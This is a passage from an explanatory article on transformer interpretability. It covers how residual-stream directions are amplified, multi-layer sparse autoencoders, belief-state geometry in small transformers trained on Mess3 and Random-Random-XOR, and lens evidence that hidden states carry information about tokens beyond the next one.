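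Even with similar coordinates, later layers respond more strongly to some directions in the stream than to others. The researchers passed single directions through the next feedforward block and measured the size of the output. In the middle layers, the block amplified token directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. For the vectors that individual neurons write, the amplification was no greater than for random directions. This is a rough test, because in normal use a block never receives one direction in isolation.

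*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained one sparse autoencoder on the states of all layers of the Pythia models. If the layers held the same features in different coordinates, translating each layer's states with the tuned lens first should have made the same features active at many layers. The effect was modest and mixed, with features spread over slightly more layers by one measure and over fewer by another, taken over many tokens. This gives little support to the idea that the layers differ only by a simple change of coordinates, but it does not rule it out, because the tuned lens is trained to match outputs and may convert the states poorly.

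### Two states with the same next-token prediction

Lenses describe a state by the words it makes more likely. A state can also hold information that doesn't affect the next token and matters only later. This is hard to study in natural text because nobody knows exactly what an ideal predictor would need to remember. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) therefore trained small transformers on sequences from simple machines whose workings they knew.

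Shai and colleagues describe a machine that writes 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three internal states, one for each step of the cycle. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point does not know which step comes next, but can assign a probability to each. They call this set of probabilities a belief state. The observer updates it after every digit by discarding the steps that could not have produced that digit and reweighting the rest.

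If the observer has seen only "01", the machine must have just written its fixed 0 and fixed 1, because a random 0 would have been followed by another 0. The random digit comes next. If the observer has seen only "10", two explanations are equally likely. Either the 1 was random and the 0 was fixed, so the fixed 1 comes next, or the 1 was fixed and the 0 was random, so the fixed 0 comes next.

| Digits seen | What comes next in the cycle | Next digit | Next two digits |
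|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | The random digit | 0 or 1, 50% each | 00 (50%), 10 (50%) |
| 10 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, 50% each | 0 or 1, 50% each | 01 (50%), 10 (25%), 11 (25%) |

The next digit has the same distribution after "01" as after "10", so even a perfect output distribution would not reveal which of the two the observer had seen. But the digit after that is certain to be 0 following "01", and is 1 with a probability of 75% following "10". For example, if the next digit is 1, the sequence "011" must continue with 0, while "101" can continue with either digit.

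A model that predicts only one digit at a time still needs the distinction somewhere to get that later prediction right. Earlier mathematical work implies that a recurrent network, which carries everything forward in a single state, must hold the distinction in that state. A transformer can recompute it from earlier positions, so Shai and colleagues treated the claim that a transformer's state also contains it as a hypothesis to test.

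### Belief states in trained transformers

Their first test used a machine called Mess3, which has three internal states and produces three different tokens. Each belief about which state the machine is in is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The beliefs that arise from all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern with gaps and fine detail at every scale. The researchers recorded the 64-dimensional vectors at the end of a trained transformer, used linear regression to find the plane that best matched the beliefs, and saw the fractal in that plane.

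Regression can find patterns by chance, so they refitted it on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, where the pattern held. When they assigned the beliefs to the wrong sequences, the predictions collapsed to a single point in the centre of the triangle. The match also improved gradually during training, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

This result complicates the manifold picture because the states form a fractal within the two-dimensional plane, and a fractal is not a smooth surface. A set of points can therefore lie in a low-dimensional space and have a simple linear readout even when no manifold describes it well.

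In Mess3, the next-token probabilities already determine the belief, so it does not show that a model keeps more than it needs for the next token. The second machine, Random-Random-XOR, was chosen because its next-token probabilities do not determine the belief. It writes two random digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer can be in any of 36 belief states, and many of these give the same next-digit probabilities.

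Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the points that represented these beliefs in the trained model. These distances closely matched the distances between the true beliefs (R² = 0.95), but matched the distances between next-digit distributions much less well (R² = 0.31). The model represented sequences at different points even when they called for the same next-digit prediction.

But this arrangement did not appear in any single layer, including the last. It appeared only when the researchers joined the vectors from all layers at a position into one long vector. Joining them also gives the regression more numbers to fit with, which by itself tends to reduce the error. The researchers' explanation is that a distinction irrelevant to the next token can disappear before the output layer, as long as earlier layers have made it available to later positions. The final hidden state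 may therefore be the worst place to look for information about tokens after the next one.

The researchers did not intervene on these beliefs, so the experiments do not show whether the models use them. A linear arrangement is also not necessary, since in 2024 Rick Goldstein built by hand a transformer that solves the Random-Random-XOR task perfectly without one. The machines in the experiments had at most five internal states, but a comparable machine for natural language would have far more states than a hidden state has coordinates. A language model could then hold only a compressed version of the belief, and the theory does not yet specify what the compression would keep.

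### Information about later words

The evidence from real language models is less complete but consistent with this. *Future Lens*, a 2023 paper by Koyena Pal and colleagues, found that a single hidden state carries information about several upcoming tokens. The middle layers gave the most accurate predictions of distant tokens, as one would expect if the last layers mainly encode the next token.

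Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues tested directly whether a model uses such information. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 completes the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The Jacobian lens already ranked "fight" highly at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the swap also changed the word before the rhyme.

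Some content never reaches the output. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens ranked "nine" highly and then, in later layers, "seven". In the last layers, "edly", the token needed to finish the word, replaced both, so the output distribution reflected only the copying.

Elie's experiments suggest that this kind of influence fades quickly. A small change to a state affected the next position's output at most a quarter as much as the output at its own position, and only 3 to 6% as much when the change was made in the deepest layers. In texts of 4,096 tokens, the effect of a middle-layer change kept declining. In texts of 128 tokens, it seemed to level off after about 12 tokens, but this was largely because the texts were short.

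This is consistent with the proof that two different prompts almost never give exactly the same output distribution. In a trained transformer, the probabilities after "01" and "10" would differ slightly, perhaps in the sixth decimal place, but the difference need not be simply related to what the two sequences imply about later digits. To learn that from the probabilities, we would have to recover the prompt and run the model again, whereas we can read it from the hidden states in earlier layers with a linear map.
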